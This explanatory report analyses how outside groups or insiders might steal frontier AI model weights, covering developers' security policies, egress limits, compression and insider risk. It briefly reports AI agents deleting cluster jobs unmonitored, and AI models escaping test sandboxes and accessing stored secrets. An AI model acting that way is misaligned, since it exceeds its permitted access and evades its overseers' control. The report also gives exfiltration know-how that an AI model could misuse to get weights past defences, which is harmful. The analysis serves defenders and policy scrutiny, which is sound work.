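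The ASL-3 standard covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that attack many targets without singling one out. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. This scope resembles OC3, except that it excludes those insiders. Under the policy, Anthropic also had to follow the RAND report's guidance where appropriate.

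A model needed this protection if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Hacktivists matter here even if they have no interest in weapons, because they might publish the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic excluded the most capable states because it expected further testing to confirm that such a model would not make those states much more dangerous.

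The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or backing and could develop new attacks using zero-days. A hacktivist group with serious help from an intelligence service might therefore have fallen outside the standard. Anthropic would have found it hard to apply this exclusion to a group like Silent Crow, because nobody has publicly identified its members or possible backers.

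Anthropic's policy listed hacktivists among the attackers the company aimed to stop, but this is weak evidence that they would fail. The policy also required regular tests in which independent experts would try to break in, and the company expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security-related work. However, Anthropic did not promise to publish enough detail for outsiders to check the result.

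The list that names hacktivists comes from the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so it shows what Anthropic aimed for then and is not good evidence of its current commitments. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, and had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Version 3.0 kept the principle that certain capabilities call for stronger protection, but it presents a table of thresholds and protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now also publishes reports that estimate the risk from its models, and safety roadmaps with detailed goals.

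### What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to define a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, a category that includes hacktivists. Developers must then choose protections that meet the goal, and may replace the Code's listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

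The Code is more specific about insiders. Its measures include background checks on people who could reasonably get access to unreleased weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance in another way. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support for it, while Meta said it would not sign.

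The security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible if the main worry is misuse, because a thief would gain little that isn't already public. A hack-and-leak would still embarrass the developer, though, and activists might steal an older model to prove that they could.

If someone steals a model's weights and the theft amounts to a serious security breach, the developer has to report it to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. Notion took longer than that to find out which customer conversations it had lost through Fireworks AI, so a developer's first report might lack many details. The Code lets the developer add them later.

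The Code lets developers decide how capable an attacker to prepare for. It mentions the RAND report as an example of guidance they can compare their defences with, but a developer's security goal only has to take account of what its models can do now and are likely to do later. It doesn't have to specify an OC level. Two developers could therefore both promise to stop non-state attackers while one prepares for a lone hacker with a few weeks available, as at Hacking Team, and the other for a team that returns after it is first removed, as at Aeroflot.

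## What would an outside group need to steal a frontier model's weights?

To steal and use a frontier model's weights, an outside group would have to get into the developer's network, find a usable copy, get read access to it, copy it out unnoticed and run it elsewhere. Hacktivists have done most of this with other kinds of data, at companies with weak security. Frontier developers say they have defences against each step. The most unusual defence is to limit how fast data can leave the network, so that a thief would have to stay hidden for weeks or months to copy such a large file.

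| What the group must do | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Reach the internal network | Physical security keys, approved software only, checks on suppliers' code |
| Find usable weights | Few copies, none on staff computers, decoys |
| Gain the right to read them | Few authorised readers, approval by two people, interfaces that don't release the file |
| Copy them out unnoticed | Limits on outgoing data, monitoring |
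| Run the model | Encryption of the file, separate protection for the model's design and software |

### Getting in and finding the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists four ways an attacker might get in: through employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins or coercion, and cloud services. The company lets only approved programs run on those devices, which it says blocks "less sophisticated malware". That would stop many amateurs but do less against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password, so Anthropic also requires staff to have a physical security key.

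The specialised software around AI models may be easier to exploit. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's research on weight theft, called this infrastructure "shockingly insecure". He said that outsiders rarely audit the built-in software of AI chips, and that the makers of some widely used tools warn against using them where security matters. Developers may have fixed some of these weaknesses since 2024, but they have also been adding new systems quickly.

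Once inside, the intruder has to find the weights. Nevo and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Some developers seem not to have done so, as *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware. If that includes laptops, those developers fall short of even the second of RAND's five security levels. An intruder who finds such a copy can avoid most of the defences around the main one.

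Anthropic also uses decoys, which are systems or files that no employee has any reason to open. They are a particular problem for outsiders, who have to explore an unfamiliar network and can't easily tell a decoy from a real system or file.

### Gaining the right to read the weights

An intruder who finds the weights file still needs an account that can open it. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one account would also have to deceive the second person or take over that person's account. At Hacking Team, by contrast, Phineas Fisher needed only the passwords of one administrator, whose access was permanent.

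The risk of theft also rises with the number of people authorised to read the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a company is 98% sure it can trust each of 50 employees, there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one of them would leak the weights. The same arithmetic applies to stolen accounts. If an outsider has a 2% chance of taking over any given reader's account, the chance of getting at least one is about 64% with 50 readers and 18% with ten. Requiring two people to approve access reduces the risk further, because one stolen account is no longer enough.

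Most employees don't need permission to read the weights, since they can use the model through an interface that doesn't release them. Nevo and colleagues recommended strengthening these interfaces against theft. They also recommended confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. They considered this harder to introduce than their other urgent recommendations.

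An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows the difference between using a model and reading its weights. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key, which gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that nobody accessed the weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

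Offering a model only through an interface doesn't prevent others from imitating it. In September 2026, American agencies said that six AI companies based in China had used large numbers of queries to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic is trying to hinder this technique, called distillation, partly by shortening and rewording some of the text its models produce while working. But the company expects that closing off such routes will make stealing the weights more attractive, ai.rud.is reports.

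### How long would it take to copy the file?

A hypothetical 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to transfer at various speeds, both at full size and compressed to a quarter of that size.

| Speed | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
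| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Two terabytes is a reasonable estimate of a frontier model's size, though most of the true figures are secret. A reader commenting on the online post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates 1 to 10 terabytes and quotes Anthropic's February 2026 reference to "multi-terabyte model weights".

An outside group could copy a file of that size if nobody watches outgoing traffic. Fisher copied 290 gigabytes from Hacking Team on 6 June 2015. If that took a full day, copying 2 terabytes at the same speed would have taken about a week, and Fisher had access for six weeks. The victim's network would probably have been the only limit on how fast the thief could copy the file.

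Developers can therefore slow a thief down with egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes Anthropic's limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. Anthropic expects eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's network. To set up the limits, Anthropic also had to work out which data normally leaves its systems, which makes unusual traffic easier to notice.

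A limit helps mainly by giving the defenders more time to notice the theft. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 2% chance of noticing it on any given day. A thief who needs 4.4 hours would almost certainly finish before being caught. One who needs 18.5 days has about a 31% chance of being caught, and one who needs 185 days has a 98% chance. If nobody is looking, the daily chance is close to zero and the limit only delays the theft.

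A slow theft thus requires a sustained intrusion, which few hacktivists have managed. AntiSec had some access to Stratfor for about 20 days, barely long enough to copy 2 terabytes at 10 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about six months, roughly as long as Silent Crow and the Cyber Partisans claim to have spent inside Rosstat. State-backed spies have stayed hidden for longer. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a Russian espionage group tampered with a software company's updates and had undetected access to some of its customers for about 14 months, according to Nevo's interview. That would be enough time even at 1 megabit per second.

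### Why can't developers set the limit very low?

A developer can't set its egress limit below the amount of data it needs to send to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. On those figures, if the limit were the only defense, a thief could take the whole model in about a day, or in two days if the model were 2 terabytes.

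This estimate assumes that the thief uses the whole connection. The reader who estimated the size of the weights pointed out that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. To stay hidden, the thief can use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. If the limit is 1.2 terabytes a day and customers use 1 terabyte, the thief can take 200 gigabytes a day and needs ten days to copy the 2-terabyte model.

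A developer could also limit the speed of outgoing data much more severely on a system that only stores weights than on one that answers customers, because the storage system has little reason to send data to the outside world. Limits of 1 or 10 megabits per second are more realistic for the storage system than for the one serving customers.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits as a defense in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He predicted that the lifetime output of a company's most powerful model would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. If the output were 1,000 times as large, a thief who hid the weights in 0.1% of it would need the model's entire lifetime to get them all out. Using 1% would take a tenth of the lifetime but would be easier to detect.

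Hiding stolen weights in a model's answers is a serious possibility because the developer can't simply switch that channel off. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who fully controls the machine that runs the model and has an accomplice outside the company. The attacker benefits from the enormous number of requests customers normally make, but the developer knows what the machine should be producing and can check whether an answer came from the model.

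Anthropic has built a prototype of such a check, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it updated in October 2026. The prototype tests whether answers sent to real customers came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company also began attaching digital signatures to internal traffic between its models and other systems. The signatures have so far caught one harmless error, which shows that they can detect a rare fault but not that they would catch a thief trying to avoid detection.

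Egress limits also do nothing to stop someone from stealing a disk. They protect the weights only if they cover every copy, and they may not cover one on a researcher's computer.

### How does compression help both sides?

The developer can slow theft by compressing text before it leaves the data centre and lowering its daily limit on outgoing data to match. Ordinary language compresses well because it is very predictable, but weights generally don't. If compression reduced 1 terabyte of daily text to 100 gigabytes, the developer could lower the limit by the same factor, and a 2-terabyte model would take 20 days to steal instead of two.

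*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further and suggests that a developer's most capable models could answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply to the customer. Very little data would have to leave the stronger models' machines, so the limit on outgoing data could be very strict, but customers would lose some of what the stronger models could have written.

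Thieves can also compress the weights, mainly by storing each number less precisely. Developers do this too, to save money. According to the comment on model sizes, one model would take up about 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits per number and 3 terabytes at 8 bits. A thief can compress the weights further than a developer would, because a copy that makes too many mistakes for paying customers may still be good enough to publish or misuse.

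In the earlier illustration, a thief copying 2 terabytes at 1 megabit per second had about a 2% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size cuts the time to 46 days and raises that chance to about 39%. A model compressed this heavily may or may not remain useful, depending on the model and how much the developer has already compressed it.

A smaller model weakens the defence in the same way. At 10 megabits per second, a 200-gigabyte model would take less than two days to copy. AI companies often sell small, cheap models alongside their largest one, so a limit designed around the largest model may do little to protect the others. A small model would be less useful to a thief, but it might satisfy activists who wanted to prove that they could steal from the company.

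### Running the stolen model

After copying the weights, the group would need the model's architecture, software to run it, suitable computers and someone who understands machine learning. Nevo said that a thief can't always work out the full architecture from the weights, but he called them "fairly small potatoes" compared with training the model. These needs are probably a bigger problem for volunteers than for a state. If the developer stores the weights encrypted, the thief also needs the key to use the copy.

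A group that only wanted to publish the weights could leave most of these problems to other people. It would still have to know whether its copy was complete and working, since announcing a file that nobody can run would soon embarrass the group.

### Do AI companies meet the standards they claim?

Anthropic claims that its protections would stop hacktivists. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it added more than 100 security controls for its ASL-3 standard, and 5.2% of its staff were in security-related roles in May 2025, just above the 5% minimum it had anticipated. In its roadmap, the company writes that it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This caution is sensible, but it means Anthropic's claim describes its efforts as much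 as their results.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on the weights, according to ai.rud.is, including two-person approval, egress limits and a requirement that the most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version and didn't identify which six. Publishing the caveats might help attackers, but without them readers can't tell whether the exceptions are trivial. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop states that use new chains of zero-days.

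Critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate spies. The post takes this to include spies working for its cloud providers, and argues that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them.

Anthropic responds that its partners have to maintain equivalent controls, such as restricted access, records of who did what, and protection against their own staff. The two sides also appear to define insiders differently. The ASL-3 standard excludes people who can access the systems that process the weights, and it's unclear how many of a cloud provider's employees that covers. The critics are right that a contract doesn't guarantee good security, but their main example, a spy inside a cloud provider,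 is much better placed than a group of outside activists. The number of hosts is more relevant to hacktivists, because each additional host is another place to attack, and Anthropic said in the August report that its hosts' security varies.

Several incidents show that safeguards at AI companies don't always work as intended:

- For eleven months, from May 2025, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 outside workers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting also switched off the records that might have revealed the problem, ai.rud.is reports.
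- An AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on an Anthropic computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Monitoring did not cover the agent, and staff noticed only because of the deletions.
- In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was supposed to isolate them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported.
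- Anthropic's models reached the internet from tests that were meant to be closed, because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These incidents are good evidence that a company can believe a control is working when it isn't. But none of them was a theft of weights by outsiders, and the AI agents started inside a test system, where a hacktivist would not be. The deleted jobs are the most worrying for weight theft, because someone copying a file would not have left such an obvious sign.

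Other developers also promise to secure their weights. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements they share. These policies describe what the companies intend to do, so they are weak evidence about the controls that any of them has in place.

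Nevo and colleagues found in 2024 that frontier developers had not fully implemented even the security measures they rated as urgent, most of which they thought feasible within about a year. Anthropic has since reported taking some of these steps, including planning against the main ways of stealing weights and adding several layers of defence. It has also introduced preliminary limits on outbound data, although Nevo and colleagues listed physical bandwidth limits among the more advanced measures, which they thought might take about five years. According to its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to greatly strengthen its internal systems by July 2027.

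In May 2026 the company doubted that isolating its most important systems from the internet would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Isolation would make theft by an outside group much harder, because the group would first need a way into systems it couldn't reach over the internet.

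### What have independent auditors published?

Anthropic has several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required outside audits. These are useful evidence that the company has ordinary controls and follows them. But the standards are written for businesses in general, and a company can meet them without showing that it could stop a determined group from stealing its weights. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports with customers in confidence instead of publishing them.

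Outside auditors reviewed the early design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, and the company says they made important suggestions. Anthropic also hires specialists to simulate attacks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes this work but does not include the auditors' findings, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* is an independent review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Using some confidential material, the reviewers concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The section was about AI systems automating research, so the review does not directly address weight theft, but it shows that an outside organisation can examine confidential evidence and publicly disagree with the company.

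A METR employee also spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI systems and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. A similar test of the security around the weights would be much more informative than another certificate, particularly if the auditor published how far the testers got, how long they stayed hidden and how much data they could have copied.

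## How much would help from an insider or contractor change?

An employee with permission to read a model's weights could spare an outside group most of the work of stealing them. Other insiders could give the group a way in, or documents worth leaking, but usually not the weights. In April 2026 a small online group used Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, with the help of a contractor's login, but did not get a copy of the model. In the best-known cases of companies losing data through bribed or dishonest staff, the staff were motivated by money or business ambitions. It is much less clear how often an employee would help for ideological reasons.

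### What could each kind of insider provide?

An insider is a person whose job gives legitimate access to an organisation's systems or information. That covers people with very different access.

| Insider | What the group no longer has to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can read the weights | Break in, find the file, take over an account that can open it | Getting a second person's approval, copying the file out unnoticed, running the model |
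| Staff who cannot | Break in, and perhaps search for the file | Gaining the right to read it, and every later step |
| Contractors | Break into the systems they work on | Often getting from those systems to the developer's own network, and every later step |
| Employees of cloud or data-centre suppliers | Reach the machines that hold the weights | Getting past encryption and the supplier's controls, and every later step |

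Staff who can read the weights would be by far the most useful to hacktivists. At Anthropic they still need a colleague's approval, which Anthropic says is meant to make a single compromised account less dangerous. This probably works less well against a dishonest employee, who can truthfully describe a real project and ask a colleague who has approved similar requests before. But the employee has to make the request under their own name. Unlike Phineas Fisher, who stole from Hacking Team and remained unidentified, an employee who took the weights would be on a short list of suspects.

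Limits on outgoing data also slow insiders down, because permission to read a file doesn't make the connection any faster. An insider who could carry a disk out of the building would avoid those limits, which is one reason physical access matters.

Staff who can't read the weights outnumber those who can, and RAND (2024) notes that many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture. One of them could explain the architecture to hacktivists who had already stolen the weights. They could also tell hacktivists where the company keeps copies of the weights, which an outsider might need weeks to find out.

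In the earlier estimates from RAND's scores, a lone professional hacker had about a 10% chance of deceiving an employee, widening access and finding a poorly protected copy. If a willing employee provides the way in, only the last two steps remain and the chance rises to 15%. If the employee also knows where to find such a copy, it rises to 50%. These figures are for an average technology company, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages. Knowing where a poorly protected copy is would help more than a login, but only if such a copy exists.

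An employee who can't read the model's weights could contribute much more to a hack-and-leak than to model theft. Someone with access to staff chats or an internal safety assessment can copy them without help from hackers. The group might then only have to publish the material and protect its source.

Contractors' access depends on their work. A person who tests a model's answers may be able to use the model but have no account on the developer's internal network. An engineer hired for six months might have nearly the same access as a permanent employee.

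Help from cloud and data-centre employees is harder to assess because they may have physical access to a machine without being able to read what is on it. Amazon says its Nitro System, which runs many of its cloud servers, gives its staff no way to access customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Sceptics reply that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated hardware protections. A technician who sympathised with activists would probably not have unlimited access, and would also have to work out which machines held the model.

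### Why does RAND rank one insider with a criminal group?

RAND's third attacker level (OC3) includes a disgruntled employee, who may have no money and little knowledge of hacking, because RAND classifies operations by their capabilities as well as their resources. Legitimate access can replace months of skilled work. A criminal group might spend most of its time and budget trying to get the access that the employee already has.

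With the right employee's help, a few hacktivist volunteers who would otherwise count as OC1 could carry out an OC3 operation without becoming more skilled themselves. But they would gain only that employee's access. If their contact changed jobs or backed out, they would have to start again, whereas a criminal team that loses one way in can look for another.

Putting all insiders at one level also hides large differences between them. OC3 probably overstates a support worker's ability to reach the weights. It may understate the danger from an engineer who works with the weights every day and could be better placed to steal them than any criminal group.

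### Which insiders did Anthropic exclude from its security standard?

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The company still promised strong protection against "basic insiders", who have no such access.

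Anthropic called this a minor revision. In the policy's list of changes, it based the revision on the two dangers the standard was meant to address. The first was that amateurs might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's scenarios involved many people with unrestricted use of a model, and it thought they were more likely to get this through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. The second danger was AI systems that could do AI research, where Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the systems themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

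The argument about weapons is weaker if a hacktivist steals the weights and publishes them, because one dishonest employee would then be enough to give many people unrestricted use of the model.

Critics also suspected that Anthropic had lowered a requirement it couldn't meet, because it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard eight days after the change. They acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old requirement but cost too much to keep. There isn't enough public information to tell which explanation is right.

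Another criticism, more relevant to outside groups, is that a company can't treat insiders and outsiders as separate problems. Attackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so defences that would fail against a dishonest engineer might also fail against a hacker using that engineer's login. This criticism is largely right, although the hacker would also need the engineer's physical security key and would have to convince the colleague who approves the request.

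The dispute resumed in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which made an argument about corporate spies at cloud providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to cloud environments without exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later said briefly that the May amendment addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams dedicated to stealing from their partners.

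Much of the disagreement was about who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he consulted had assumed the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, most or all of them at Anthropic. He estimated it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud providers with access to the relevant machines. Karnofsky didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He later said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorisation, and wasn't sure why the policy used broader wording. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against cloud employees who had access only to the machines, though he said he didn't know all the details.

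The size of the group matters even if almost everyone in it is honest. If, for illustration, one person in 10,000 would help activists steal a model, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 0.7% for 75 people and 22% for 2,500. Nobody knows the real proportion, but a company that excludes a group from its security standard should at least be clear about the group's size.

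The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy deals with insiders differently. Anthropic plans to have AI systems search its records of AI development for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. Anthropic also recommends that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, should not be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation applies only once AI can automate research in certain fields, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

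### How did an online group get to use Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could test and secure their own systems. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. Members of a private online forum began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

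The forum was a channel on Discord, a chat service, for people looking for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had a legitimate login. The group combined this login with details about Anthropic's past practices from the data breach at Mercor, the training data supplier, which let it guess where the new model was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The group tried several approaches before it succeeded, according to Davies, in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*.

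Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. The source also said that members had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to avoid being noticed. That claim is harder to check, and the source has a reason to make the group look harmless.

The group gained use of Mythos but not its weights, so its access could still be revoked. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating access through a supplier's environment. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's systems.

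That statement came early in the investigation, but it is consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes what appears to be the same incident. The report also describes access to several models, which fits the source's claim that the group could use other unreleased models. It gives a different method, a flaw that let contractors obtain a digital key, but both accounts could be true if the contractor's login opened the system that had the flaw.

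Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, said the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack". David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. His explanation is plausible, although this leak came through a contractor hired to evaluate models rather than one of those companies. Adding testers increases the number of people who might share a login, but not the number who can copy the weights.

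The case is therefore good evidence that a group with one cooperative contractor can get past a developer's restrictions on who uses a model. It is weak evidence about theft because the group doesn't seem to have tried to take the weights. Its members had no known political cause and seem to have been curious about new models, much like the journalist who gave Internet Feds his Tribune Company login because he wanted to join its private chats.

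### How have outsiders recruited insiders before?

Lapsus$, an extortion group whose known members were mostly teenagers, advertised for insiders in 2022. On its public Telegram channel, it offered to buy remote access to company networks from employees of telephone companies, software makers and call centres, and said it didn't need them to steal any data. Microsoft, one of its victims, reported that the group had paid employees and suppliers of the companies it attacked for logins and for approving its login attempts. Lapsus$ stole source code from several large technology companies, so this kind of help could lead to a serious theft.

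A later group, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, also sought insiders. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike said it had fired an employee who had shared pictures of his screen with outsiders. The group published some of the pictures, but CrowdStrike said nobody had broken into its systems. An employee can therefore give a group something to publish without giving it lasting access.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its support workers outside the United States. The workers copied personal data on less than 1% of the exchange's monthly users, which the criminals wanted to use to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. The criminals also demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay. The workers had access to customers' records because they needed them to answer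 questions, but they could not reach the keys that control customers' funds. Support workers at an AI company would probably be able to expose users' conversations but not the model weights.

In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the chips and software behind its AI supercomputers to a personal account on his own initiative. He continued for about a year while secretly working with technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. His case shows that an engineer at a leading AI developer could copy valuable files for months. But these were technical documents, which are much smaller than a frontier model's weights and easier to hide among ordinary work.

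None of these cases was ideological. Lapsus$ wanted money and notoriety, the people who bribed Coinbase's workers wanted money, and Ding had business ambitions that prosecutors said would also benefit the Chinese government. Hacktivists could also advertise for insiders, since a post on Telegram costs nothing, but few could match the bribes. They would also attract people they couldn't trust, because an employer or the police could easily answer the advertisement, and a single informant did great damage to LulzSec.

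Ideological insiders do exist. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, copied a large number of secret documents and gave them to journalists in 2013 because he objected to the agency's surveillance. He is a better precedent than Ding for an insider acting on principle, and he shows that a contractor can sometimes reach very sensitive material. But he did not join a group of hackers, and the documents he took were direct evidence of what he wanted to expose.

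### Does disagreement among staff make ideological help more likely?

Many people who work on AI disagree publicly with their employers. In June 2024, for example, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak openly about risks. But public dissent and resignations are not evidence that anyone is willing to steal. The signatories wanted lawful ways to raise concerns, and someone who resigns in protest normally loses access to the company's systems.

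Disagreement could still make help somewhat more likely, because it gives more people a motive other than money. The kind of disagreement matters more than the amount. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous has a strong reason not to give its weights to strangers, but might leak a safety assessment the company had kept secret. Someone who believes powerful models should belong to everyone has more reason to take the weights, but could also go to work for a developer that publishes its models.

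Employees would also risk far more than most volunteers do. They could lose a well-paid career and go to prison, and investigators would start with the few people who had access. Those risks probably deter nearly everyone who is merely unhappy with a decision, but they may not deter someone who believes the company is about to cause a disaster. A low average willingness to help is therefore not completely reassuring.

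Companies can reduce insiders' motive to help hacktivists by giving critics another way to raise concerns. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, lets them choose who receives the report, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These channels help only if employees believe someone will act on their reports.

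Openness inside a company also creates a risk of leaks. Anthropic shares the full versions of its risk reports with at least 200 employees so that they can object if the public version leaves out something important. Any of them could leak the missing passages, including the caveats about security controls that the company removed from the August report. Such a leak would be damaging and possibly useful to attackers, but those employees would not need permission to read the weights, and most probably do not have it.

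## Can AI hacking tools give hacktivists the skill for sustained intrusion?

Few hacktivists can count on a sympathetic insider, but anyone can pay for an AI tool that writes and runs attack code. One person using these tools can already do much of the technical work of an intrusion, at least against poorly defended organisations. The tools don't supply a login, patience or protection from the police, and published tests have not yet shown whether they could keep an intruder hidden from a capable security team for weeks.

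### What do AI tools add?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. This suits hacking because intruders spend much of their time on attempts that fail, and an agent can keep trying after a person might give up, as long as somebody pays to run it.

AI tools can supply technical knowledge that a volunteer lacks and do routine work faster than a person. They can also add labor, since an agent can explore one network while the hacker sleeps or works on another. This matters most to small groups. Only a handful of the Cyber Partisans carry out intrusions, and Phineas Fisher apparently worked alone.

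AI can also sort stolen files. Few journalists reported on the Russian leaks of 2022, partly because the files were in Russian and hard to search. A language model can translate such an archive and pick out messages that look important, though somebody still has to check them. This makes a hack-and-leak more effective but doesn't help someone stealing model weights, which need no sorting.

### How have attackers used AI in real break-ins?

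The best-documented cases involve criminals or attackers whose motives are unclear. FunkSec is the closest to hacktivism.

| Case | Attacker | Duration | Victims | Work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | One person or a small group | December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | At least nine agencies | About 75% of the remote hacking activity |
| Aur0ra | Russian-speaking ransomware gang | 8 April to 21 May 2026 | At least seven firms | Unknown; one estimate is that it made the hackers 30% to 50% faster |
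| Online retailers | One operator who wanted money | From July 2026 | At least 27 companies in six days | Almost the whole attack |
| FunkSec | Inexperienced hackers with hacktivist ties | From late 2024 | More than 85 claimed in about a month, many of them doubtful | Help with writing malware |

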